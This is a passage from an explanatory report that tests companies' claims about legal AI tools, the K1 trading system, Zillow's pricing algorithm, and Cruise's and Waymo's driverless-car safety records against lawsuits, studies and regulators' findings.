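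Thomson Reuters responded that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy. It said it had tested hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a third settling disagreements. It suggested that the study had included types of question that its customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues accepted that their questions were deliberately hard and that their figures did not estimate the error rate in everyday use, since only the companies know what lawyers actually ask. They were testing the companies' claim that retrieval had solved the problem of hallucinations.

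Both figures could be right for their own sets of questions. But strange questions do not explain the difference well, because accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions and hallucination rates were high on general research questions too. Even by the company's own figure, about one answer in ten is inaccurate. Customers had submitted more than 1.5 million questions to the tool by August 2024, which at that rate would mean about 150,000 inaccurate answers.

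LexisNexis said that the researchers had never contacted it, that they defined hallucination more broadly than it did, and that its own analysis suggested a much lower rate, though it did not give a figure. It also said it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the tests. Magesh and colleagues acknowledged that their results did not cover that version. LexisNexis (2024) still promoted the parts of the study in which it had outperformed Thomson Reuters.

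The two sides also disagreed about how much harm a bad citation does. Dahn (2024) argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer carries little risk, because a lawyer who reads the source will notice. Magesh and colleagues considered such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. Dahn's argument depends on lawyers reading every source, and he wrote that they would have to check every answer even if the error rate fell to 1%. He also wanted to replace the word "hallucinations" with "errors", because people often take "hallucinations" to mean only fabrications and customers care about other mistakes at least as much, which is also a good argument against LexisNexis's slogan.

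### The claim that the evidence could support

The companies could have said that their tools hallucinated less often than a general chatbot without a search function. The 2024 results support this claim for all three products, and a buyer could have checked it. Thomson Reuters probably had some evidence for the claim before the study, since Dahn said that in the company's own tests GPT-4 and similar models made up cases "all the time". To be honest, the companies would also have had to say that the tools still made mistakes and sometimes failed to answer. Thomson Reuters could not truthfully have claimed that its complete answers were more reliable than GPT-4's.

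The stronger promises went beyond the evidence. Thomson Reuters said it avoided plausible but false answers, yet Dahn wrote that the company knew before the launch that its answers would not always be free of errors. From the start, a notice on the product's home page warned users of occasional inaccuracies, so the company was more candid with existing customers than with readers of its marketing. Casetext's claim could not be defended by interpreting it narrowly. A model confined to reliable sources can still misread them, although Magesh and colleagues did not test CoCounsel, so their study does not show how often it failed.

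LexisNexis's claim is harder to judge. If "hallucination-free" means only that a linked document exists, the company's method of checking citations gave it good grounds for the claim. But LexisNexis did not say in its launch announcement that the term excluded false statements about real cases, and few buyers would have guessed it. When the company released the second version in 2024, it clarified that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". It thus warned buyers to expect mistakes, but still did not define "hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues warned that such wording could expose sellers to claims of false advertising, and American regulators had already charged investment advisers over misleading statements about AI.

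### Newer tests and court cases

General chatbots have since gained search functions, so the comparison with them needs new evidence. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, in July 2025 on 200 research questions written with large law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. ChatGPT, which could search the web, scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average for the specialist products. The specialist products scored six points higher on average for the quality of their sources. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 69% overall, against 74% to 78% for the four AI products, though the lawyers may have lost marks for writing shorter answers.

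These scores are not comparable with those of 2024, because the questions and grading were different and the questions told the products which jurisdiction to search. They do suggest that a specialist vendor can no longer assume its answers are more accurate than a general chatbot's. Thomson Reuters' *Why source quality determines AI reliability in legal work* asserts that general tools "simply can't meet domain-specific legal needs", which is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's result. The law firm Steptoe takes the opposite view in *The Weekly Inference*, describing the leading general models as capable legal researchers on their own.

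Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in Vals AI's results. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. The published scores may therefore make the industry's tools look better than they are, since a vendor that expects to do badly has a reason to withdraw. Both companies have released newer assistants, LexisNexis's Protégé and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal. LLRX's *Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) rightly cautions against applying the 2024 error rates to them.

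Court records show that specialist tools can still produce serious errors, but they don't show how often. In January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $4,000 over a motion with eight fake citations. The citations came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026).

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit described a subtler failure. A court-appointed lawyer in Kentucky had a staff member upload case documents to CoCounsel, which drafted an appeal brief against a client's sentence. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours but did not properly verify it. The brief cited only real authorities, but it attributed three false quotations to them and misrepresented two earlier decisions. It said that in one of those decisions the court had reversed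 a sentencing enhancement, which the court had actually upheld. These errors would not have broken a promise that covered only whether cited sources exist.

The judges removed the lawyer from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Citing the study by Magesh and colleagues, they warned lawyers to learn the risks of AI tools, even tools from a trusted legal technology company. The finding that CoCounsel produced the errors rests on the lawyer's admission, and the court did not examine the software.

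## The K1 trading system and Zillow's house-buying algorithm

An investor cannot check a vendor's claims about a trading algorithm the way a lawyer can check a citation, because the claims are about future prices and the vendor's evidence comes from past ones. The investment manager Tyndaris persuaded a client to let a system called K1 trade for him, while the property website Zillow used its own money to buy houses at prices guided by its algorithms. Both ventures soon lost money, and both led to lawsuits.

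### A fund without human traders

In March 2017 the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan had lunch in Dubai with Raffaele Costa of Tyndaris. Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) uses court filings to reconstruct what followed. Costa described a fund that AI would run entirely. K1, developed by the Austrian company 42.cx, would scan news and social media in real time, estimate investors' mood and predict the movement of American stock futures, which are contracts to buy or sell later at a price agreed now. It would then send orders to a broker and adjust its strategy as it learned. Li wrote to Costa that the fund was "exactly my kind of thing".

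According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), which draws on both sides' legal submissions, Li's investment company, VWM, wanted trading without human intervention to keep out emotion and bias. Tyndaris told VWM that K1 had gone through extensive backtesting and live testing. A backtest runs a trading strategy on past market data, while a live test runs it on new prices as they come in. Costa also shared simulations in which K1 made double-digit returns. He and Li later disagreed about how thorough the backtests had been.

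Live trading began in December 2017. Li put in $250 million of his own money and borrowed the rest from Citigroup, and the account peaked at $2.5 billion. At that size, a 1% loss would cost Li 10% of what he had put in.

On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 predicted that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would rise, and ordered $1.5 billion of futures on it. Inflation figures then came out higher than expected and the index fell. The position had a stop-loss (a preset level at which the broker sells to limit losses) at 1.4%. A fall of that size would lose $21 million, and the fund lost $20.5 million, about 8% of Li's cash. The index recovered within hours. This trade accounted for nearly all of VWM's total losses of about $22 million.

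### Who set the stop-loss

Li said Costa had told him that K1 would use its "deep-learning capability" to choose a suitable stop-loss each day, based on factors such as market volatility. Costa denied saying this and said he had told Li that humans would set the level. Li's lawyers called the stop-loss level on 14 February "crude and inappropriate".

Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, told Bloomberg that K1 was not designed to set stop-losses. It produced one signal for entering a position and another for leaving or changing one, and Tyndaris decided how to act on them. "I know I can detect sentiment," Mattes said. "I'm not a trader." Yet Simmons & Simmons describe stop-losses set by K1 as part of the arrangement. If Mattes was right, a human set the stop-loss that turned a temporary dip into a $20 million loss, and a promise that K1 would set it would have been false. The parties disagreed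 about whether Tyndaris had made that promise.

The two sides also argued over how often K1 would trade. It made at most one trade each morning, and on some days none, but Li said he had expected it to pick the best moments throughout the day. Costa's lawyers replied that he had described multiple daily signals as a goal for later. Li's lawyers also alleged that Costa had linked K1's technicians to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Mattes said that none of his scientific advisers had worked on Deep Blue. One of them, Vladimir Arlazarov, had developed a Soviet chess program in the 1960s, but he said he had given only general advice and had not worked on K1.

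Tyndaris sued first, for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, arguing that it had invested because Tyndaris misrepresented what K1 could do. Tyndaris denied that Costa had exaggerated and said he had never guaranteed a profit. The English High Court was due to hear the case in mid-2020, but Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025) reports that the parties settled in May of that year. The losses are on record, but no judge decided what Tyndaris had said, whether it was true or how well anyone had tested K1.

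### Why the best of many backtests looks good

A simulated return can be calculated correctly and still mean very little if the developer tried many strategies and showed the investor only the best one. The effect is easiest to see with the Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk. The ratio equals a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns (how much they vary). A strategy that beats the safe investment by an average of 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

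A worthless strategy earns no more than the safe investment in the long run, but over a few years the average difference between their returns will vary from zero by luck. If σ is the standard deviation of the strategy's yearly returns, the standard error of the average over T years is σ/√T. The Sharpe ratio divides the average by σ, so its standard error is about 1/√T, which is 0.45 for five years of data. A worthless strategy will therefore usually show a five-year ratio between −0.9 and 0.9, and it will reach 1.45 only about once in 1,700 tries.

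If a developer tests 1,000 independent worthless strategies and their results are normally distributed, the best result will by chance lie on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean. With a standard error of 0.447, that is about 1.45 above the mean. The same calculation for other numbers of strategies gives the following results.

| Worthless strategies tried on five years of data | Average Sharpe ratio of the best one |
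|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 |

The winner's expected advantage over the safe investment next year is still zero. An investor who sees only that backtest cannot tell it apart from the backtest of a strategy whose true ratio is 1.45.

Trying 1,000 strategies is easy because a program with three settings and ten values for each has 1,000 versions. These versions resemble one another, so the best result is less inflated than it would be with 1,000 independent tries. A longer price history also reduces the inflation, but slowly. Twenty years of data would halve the ratio expected from luck alone, from 1.45 to 0.72. A live test is stronger evidence than a backtest because nobody can fit a strategy to prices that don't exist yet. This advantage doesn't hold if the vendor runs many live tests and reports only the best one.

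It is unknown whether anyone selected K1's backtests in this way, because the dispute over the testing never reached trial. K1's losses are also limited evidence about its strategy. By the same formula, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio after two months of trading is about 2.4, so even an excellent strategy could easily be losing money at that point. One bad day can show that a position was too large for its owner, but not that the predictions were worthless.

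Li had some reason to be cautious about AI funds in general. Insurance Journal cites an index of funds with AI at the core of their strategy, which returned less than half as much as the S&P 500 in the three years to 2018. The comparison is rough because hedge funds may take less risk than the stock market.

### The Zestimate becomes a cash offer

Zillow has published the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's current value, since 2006. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from their owners, made repairs and resold them. Companies in this business are known as iBuyers, short for "instant buyers", and Zillow entered after its rivals. In 2019 its chief executive, Rich Barton, set a target of 5,000 homes a month within five years.

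At first a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate before Zillow made an offer. Other models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. This description comes from an investors' complaint, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022).

On 25 February 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that the Zestimate would now be the initial cash offer for eligible homes in more than 20 cities. According to the complaint, this removed the pricing expert from the process. Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, said the change "demonstrates the confidence we have in the Zestimate" and credited the company's progress in machine learning. Claims Journal's *Zillow's Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021) reported that more than 500,000 properties were eligible.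 After an owner accepted, an inspector still visited to check that Zillow's information about the home was right.

An outsider could not have checked the part of the statement about "confidence," because confidence is not a measurement. The announcement also gave a checkable figure, a nationwide median error of 1.9% for homes on the market. This means that half of the estimates for those homes were off by less than 1.9%.

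Even if the figure was accurate, it did not show that Zillow could safely buy houses on this basis. The Zestimate drew on listing data, and a listed home's asking price is a strong clue to what it will sell for. But Zillow Offers appealed to owners who wanted to avoid listing their homes, and the announcement gave no error rate for unlisted homes. The Zestimate also estimated a home's current value, while Zillow's profit depended on its sale price some months later, after repairs.

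Zillow was willing to spend its own money, which suggests that its confidence was sincere. Tyndaris, by contrast, would have earned fees for managing Li's money. But Zillow's announcement gave no evidence that the company could forecast resale prices.

### Why accepted offers tend to be too high

Zillow also faced adverse selection, which an average error rate doesn't measure. A pricing model's errors may cancel out over all the homes it values, but a company that buys houses pays only for the errors on homes whose owners accept its offers. Owners know about problems such as a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour, and they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. The business-school case *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022) presents adverse selection as one possible reason Zillow Offers failed.

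Suppose a model's estimates of home values are right on average, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6%. The company offers exactly the estimate, and every owner knows what the home is worth. Owners accept only the half of the offers that are too high. The average of the upper half of a normal distribution centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. Even with an unbiased model, the company therefore overpays by 0.80 × 6%, or about 4.8%, on the average home it buys, which is about $19,000 on a home worth $400,000.

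Real owners are less well informed, and many will take a lower price for a quick and certain sale. If they accept any offer no more than 5% below the home's value, about 80% of them will sell, and the average overpayment falls to 2.1%. The company can also charge fees or bid below its estimate, but it will then buy fewer homes, which is a problem for a company trying to grow fast.

Wacksman told investors that Zillow wanted its average profit or loss per home to stay within two percentage points of zero. Even if the 1.9% median error had applied to the homes Zillow bought, the average overpayment would have been 2.2%, outside that range, in the simple example where owners accept only offers that are too high. This assumes normally distributed errors, for which a median error of 1.9% implies a standard deviation of 2.8%.

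### From a windfall to a closure

In the second quarter of 2021 Zillow made 5.76% per home, well above its target range. Wacksman attributed a good part of this to rising house prices. The complaint says the company had concluded that it was "under-modeling" the rise in prices and that it had missed its purchasing targets. An unexpectedly large profit is also a sign of inaccurate forecasts, though a company has less reason to worry about errors in its favour. On 15 June Zillow announced an upgrade that would let the Zestimate react faster to market trends.

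Zillow then bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down equals about $31,000 per home bought that quarter. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the quarter, and the company expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to buy.

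Barton said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) reported that he also told investors the company had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes" accurately enough for the business to be safe. In effect, he admitted that Zillow's forecasts had failed at the job the company had given them. His remarks don't show that the 1.9% figure was false, since it measured something else.

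On the November call with investors, Zillow (2021) described a swing from the gain of 5.76% per home to a loss of between 5% and 7%. Adverse selection alone is unlikely to explain the swing. If owners had exploited the model's errors in the same way throughout, Zillow would have made steady losses, but its results changed from a large profit to a large loss within months. Barton's explanation suggests that the models missed a change in the housing market, which fits this pattern better. Zillow also said that shortages of renovation and resale capacity had delayed sales, so it held houses for longer and was exposed to further price changes. Investors who sued the company offered another explanation.

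### The claims about Project Ketchup

The investors allege that Zillow responded to its missed targets with Project Ketchup, which added "overlays" to raise offers well above the prices from the algorithms and pricing analysts. Citing former employees, they say that average offers rose by 4% to 8% from late May or early June to August 2021, and that Zillow paid up to $100,000 extra for some homes. Purchases rose from an average of 1,823 homes a quarter before the overlays to 7,359 afterward. The investors also allege that Zillow tried to recover the cost by paying contractors less for renovations, that contractors began refusing jobs, and that unfinished houses piled up.

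Adding a fixed percentage to every offer would worsen adverse selection. In the earlier example, where owners accept only offers above the home's value, a 6% increase would raise the share of owners who accept from 50% to 84% and the average overpayment from 4.8% to 7.7%. If the allegations are true, part of the loss came from a decision to buy more houses rather than from the algorithm's errors. The increases would not explain the whole loss, because even an 8% increase is smaller than the swing of at least 10.8 percentage points that Zillow described.

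The lawsuit is about what Zillow told shareholders in August and September 2021, so the courts have not ruled on the February statement of confidence. In August the chief financial officer, Allen Parker, attributed the faster buying to progress in "strengthening our pricing models" and in automation. The investors say this was misleading because Zillow was not basing its prices on the algorithms and because the overlays had made the process less automated.

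On 7 December 2022 Judge Thomas Zilly allowed most of the case to proceed. At that stage a judge must assume that the complaint's factual claims are true and decide whether they make a plausible case. Zilly found it plausible that the statements about the algorithms would have misled a reasonable investor. He dismissed only the claims about Wacksman's remark that some of the improvements in profit per home were "durable", because the remark was a prediction.

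Zillow's main defence of its statements about the algorithm was that adjusting a pricing model is not really different from adjusting the prices it produces. It acknowledged not relying on the algorithms alone. The argument has some merit, since any bidder must decide how far above or below an estimate to bid. But Parker credited better models for the growth, and a company that raises its bids will buy more houses even if its models have not improved. How misleading that statement was therefore depends on how much of the growth came from the overlays, which the ruling did not decide.

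Zillow also argued that it had told investors enough by saying in August that it was "testing price elasticity in this hot housing market", meaning how sellers respond to different offers. It said the complaint did not show that high offers had created demand rather than met existing demand in a competitive market. It called some of the statements, such as the claim to be "back on track", mere puffery, the legal term for vague optimism that no reasonable investor relies on. Judge Zilly rejected the puffery argument because the statements came with verifiable purchase numbers and reasons.

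In the *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), the same court let people who bought Zillow stock between 5 August and 2 November 2021 sue as a group. Zillow had objected that the alleged misstatements did not affect its share price, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025). Zillow (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, arguing that the appeals court had not considered whether the company's later disclosures corrected its earlier statements. No court has yet decided whether Zillow misled anyone, and the trial is set for September 2027.

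### Opendoor's settlement

Opendoor, a rival that started buying houses before Zillow, faced a similar suit. Its shareholders alleged that it had overstated the abilities of its pricing algorithm, which they said failed to adjust to changing market conditions, and that it priced homes largely by hand while marketing itself as a technology company. PYMNTS's *Opendoor Settles Legal Battle Over Pricing Algorithm Claims* (2025) reported that Opendoor agreed in June 2025 to pay $39 million, subject to a judge's approval. Opendoor denied wrongdoing and said it was settling to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a long case, so the allegations remain unproven.

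Private investors sued both companies, although securities regulators have pursued other firms over false claims about AI. The plaintiffs in each suit allege that people made pricing decisions that the company credited to its software. If they are right, the companies' profits and losses are a poor measure of how well the algorithms worked, and shareholders who judged the technology by the early profits relied on the wrong evidence.

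## Cruise: a safety claim resting on five million miles

A driverless car's mistakes can injure people who never chose to rely on it. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), launched a driverless taxi service in San Francisco in September 2021. In October 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars endangered pedestrians. The company replied that its "safety record over 5 million miles continues to outperform comparable human drivers" (Laing and Welch, 2023, *Federal regulators are investigating whether Cruise robotaxis are risky to pedestrians*). Two weeks earlier, one of its cars had hit a woman and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise's managers knew about the dragging but had not told the public.

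### The human drivers in the comparison

Cruise had published figures for this kind of safety claim twice in 2023. In April, Cruise (2023) compared its first million driverless miles with human driving in San Francisco. It revised the comparison in September, and PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* describes the revision.

The human figures came from a study by the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and Virginia Tech, with support from GM and Cruise. According to Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, the researchers recorded 5.6 million miles by ride-hail drivers in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, excluding some roads with speed limits above 35 mph. The last column below shows the Cruise collision rates implied by the September percentages.

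| Type of collision | April claim | September claim | Human drivers, per million miles | Cruise, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% fewer | 65% fewer | 64.9 | about 23 |
| Driver or car mainly responsible | 92% fewer | 94% fewer | 32.5 | about 2 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 73% fewer | 74% fewer | 11.8 | about 3 |

In April, Cruise had estimated the human rate at roughly 50 collisions per million miles, and 23 is 54% fewer than 50. The apparent improvement by September therefore seems to come from a higher estimate for human drivers rather than better driving by Cruise.

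Cruise had good reason to want such a study. National statistics cover only reported crashes, as UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023) explains, and they include long stretches of quiet rural road. They show one collision per 515,000 miles, or about two per million. Cruise's cars had 36 in their first million miles, so by that comparison they would have looked about 18 times worse than human drivers. The difference between 36 and 23 is presumably contacts too slight for a human driver to report, and Cruise said it had allowed for these.

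The comparison still depended heavily on Cruise's own judgement. The company examined each of its collisions to decide who was mainly responsible, but assumed that human drivers were mainly responsible for half of theirs. The study also counted any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist as having a meaningful risk of injury. In the first million miles, pedestrians, cyclists or other vulnerable road users had touched stationary Cruise cars five times, and another collision had caused a reported injury. By the study's rule, Cruise would have had at least six such collisions instead of three, or about half the human rate instead of a quarter. Cruise may have had a fair reason for leaving out the five contacts, since nobody reported an injury from them.

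Cruise also described the comparison group too broadly. The study measured ride-hail drivers, but the April announcement said the cars had outperformed "the average human driver in San Francisco by a large margin".

### What five million miles could show

Five million miles is plenty for estimating how often cars have minor crashes. Over that distance, the ride-hail drivers in the study would have had about 325 collisions, including about 59 with a meaningful risk of injury. Even one million miles gives useful evidence. If Cruise's cars had been no safer than those drivers, the chance of their having three or fewer of the riskier collisions over that distance would have been only about 1 in 360. Cruise could therefore have claimed fewer collisions than ride-hail drivers on San Francisco's slower streets, provided it had classified the collisions fairly.

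Human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would cause about 0.06 deaths in five million miles and would have a 94% chance of causing none. A fleet ten times as deadly would still have a 55% chance of causing none. By the rule of three, five million miles without a death can only show that the death rate is probably below 60 per 100 million miles, or 50 times the human rate.

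In its April announcement, Cruise extended its safety claim from collisions to deaths. It cited a projection by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that driverless cars 10% safer than human drivers could prevent 600,000 American deaths over 35 years, and said it appeared to be "on track to far exceed" that benefit. But Cruise had driven only one million miles, over which human drivers would cause about 0.012 deaths on average.

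The same announcement did acknowledge that the record was at an early stage and that reaching statistical power would take many millions more miles. The claim in the October statement was unwarranted as worded. The statement omitted this caveat and gave no measure of safety and no counts. It also mentioned that pedestrian deaths were at an all-time high, which encouraged readers to apply the claim to deaths.

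### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise hired the engineering consultants Exponent to find the cause of the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told officials. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Exponent's report reconstructs the crash to fractions of a second.

At about 9:29 p.m. a Cruise car without passengers and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. Cruise's software was tracking both her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it did not account for that possible collision when it planned the Cruise car's route.

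The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking. She tumbled over its hood and roof and landed in the Cruise car's lane 2.1 seconds later. The Cruise car was then 21.5 feet away and moving at 18.4 mph.

After the Nissan hit her, the software classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently, and for the last time 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The software braked because it detected something in the space ahead, but it started braking only a quarter of a second before impact, slowing the car from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. The front bumper hit her, and the left front wheel ran over her.

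The software then recorded the frontal collision as a side collision. It relied on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and just before impact the sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane. As a result, the software estimated her position incorrectly. Exponent identifies this error as the root cause of what followed. If the software had recorded a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop. For the side collision it recorded, the car was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane.

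The car had already stopped in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Less than a tenth of a second after halting, the car moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped only because its left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it could have driven up to 100 feet looking for a place to pull over.

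Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because people typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. It also concluded that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and, unlike the car, would not have driven on without investigating.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, is more critical of the car's driving before the impact. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, which Koopman considers a possible breach of California's rules on pedestrians in crosswalks. Koopman also argues that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane. It would have had to react instantly, because Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when braking could have prevented the impact. But the software could have responded earlier, to the Nissan's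 collision, and braking at any time in the 2.1 seconds after that collision would have been early enough. Exponent concluded that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had responded to that collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation.

### What Cruise told reporters and regulators

The first news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise's managers had a video showing the Nissan hitting the woman first, and they focused on correcting the story. They issued a statement at 12:53 a.m. that did not mention the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, they did not yet know about it.

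At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had driven on after stopping, then added that the woman had apparently been underneath it. Senior managers discussed this at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to change the statement. Well into the afternoon, Cruise's press team kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". When a *Forbes* reporter asked about the dragging two days later, Cruise did not answer.

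For officials, the plan was to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then wait for questions.

| Officials | What happened on 3 October | When they got or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video kept cutting out, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | Cruise sent it that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Most Cruise staff present recalled playing the full video; the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop | Cruise uploaded it on 13 October |
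| California Public Utilities Commission | A Cruise employee phoned and did not mention the dragging; the two sides disagree about whether he offered the video | Cruise sent it on 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly, and officials asked why the car had moved | They saw it at the meeting |

Cruise's staff understood how important the dragging was. Notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting show that a company lawyer considered it the "biggest issue". When the engineer's home internet connection interrupted the video, nobody told the officials what they had missed.

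Cruise also had to give NHTSA a written account of events before, during and after the crash. Its 3 October report left out the dragging. About a week later, Cruise repeated that account in a follow-up and reported no updates. A paralegal prepared both reports, and no lawyer reviewed the second. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

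Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It blamed the omissions on poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find enough evidence to conclude that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. One of its main arguments was that Cruise was unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video on the same day that it was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. But the firm also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging, and it did not interview the regulators.

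Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that GM was also the firm's client and that the report reveals almost nothing about GM's role. Smith also objects to the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, and argues that the report's evidence shows Cruise misled the public, at some point intentionally, but that its conclusions understate this. The conclusions call Cruise's conduct toward the press "untrue and inappropriate" but don't call it deliberate. Luu, who compared the report with five news stories about it, thought the full text made Cruise look both better and worse than the coverage did.

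In November 2024 Cruise admitted more than its lawyers had found. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, it agreed to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. This doesn't strictly contradict the lawyers' finding, which was provisional and, in Cruise's own summary, covered only the oral briefings of 3 October. The charge concerned a written report. On that report, the admission is stronger evidence than the lawyers' finding, because the lawyers were working for Cruise and its owner.

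### The penalties and the closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the dragging. Cruise publicly acknowledged the dragging the same day and soon halted its driverless service nationwide. On 2 November it recalled the driving systems of 950 cars for a software update that it said would have kept the car still after the collision.

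NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for the incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The agency also required a plan for better reporting (CarPro, *GM's Cruise Fined $2 Million for Falsifying Crash Records*). In the criminal case, Cruise received a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company meets their conditions, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle the utilities commission's case over the company's disclosures. GM closed the robotaxi service in December 2024.

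### How the safety record and the omission worked together

Cruise's claim about five million miles was too broad, regardless of the crash. The company also gave a misleading account of the crash, and evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers would not change that.

Cruise left out that the car had driven on with a person underneath. The omission mattered more because Cruise's statistics could barely reflect what had gone wrong, and only a full description of the incident could show it. The crash added one to the count of all collisions and one to the count of collisions with a risk of injury, just as it would have if the car had stayed where it first stopped. It might not have counted among the collisions for which Cruise was mainly responsible, since police found the Nissan's driver most at fault.

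On 3 October Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the evidence did not justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning a very rare event. But Cruise could not tell from five million miles of driving how often the software would make the same mistake after hitting someone, because its cars had hardly ever hit a pedestrian. The DMV had left its briefing that day unaware of the dragging, so it could not challenge the decision. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on San Francisco's streets for three more weeks.

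## Waymo: a crash record confirmed by outsiders and a school-bus fix that did not hold

Waymo, Alphabet's subsidiary and Cruise's main rival, has far more evidence for its safety claim and publishes most of it. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company says they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Researchers funded by insurers have confirmed that the cars crash less often, though their research covered an earlier period and included milder crashes.

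In November 2025 Waymo told the school district in Austin, Texas, that it had updated its software to keep its cars from illegally passing stopped school buses, but the cars continued to do so.

### How Waymo matches its crashes with human ones

Because driverless fleets report more minor scrapes than human drivers do, Waymo bases its headline claims on three kinds of more serious crash: those that injure anyone, set off an airbag, or cause a serious injury or death. It counts these crashes regardless of fault, but leaves out those in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was parked in a valid space.

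NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police count for human drivers by 0.68. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for the other two kinds of crash, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

The human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Because some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the rates toward the areas where its cars drive most. The resulting human rates are 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

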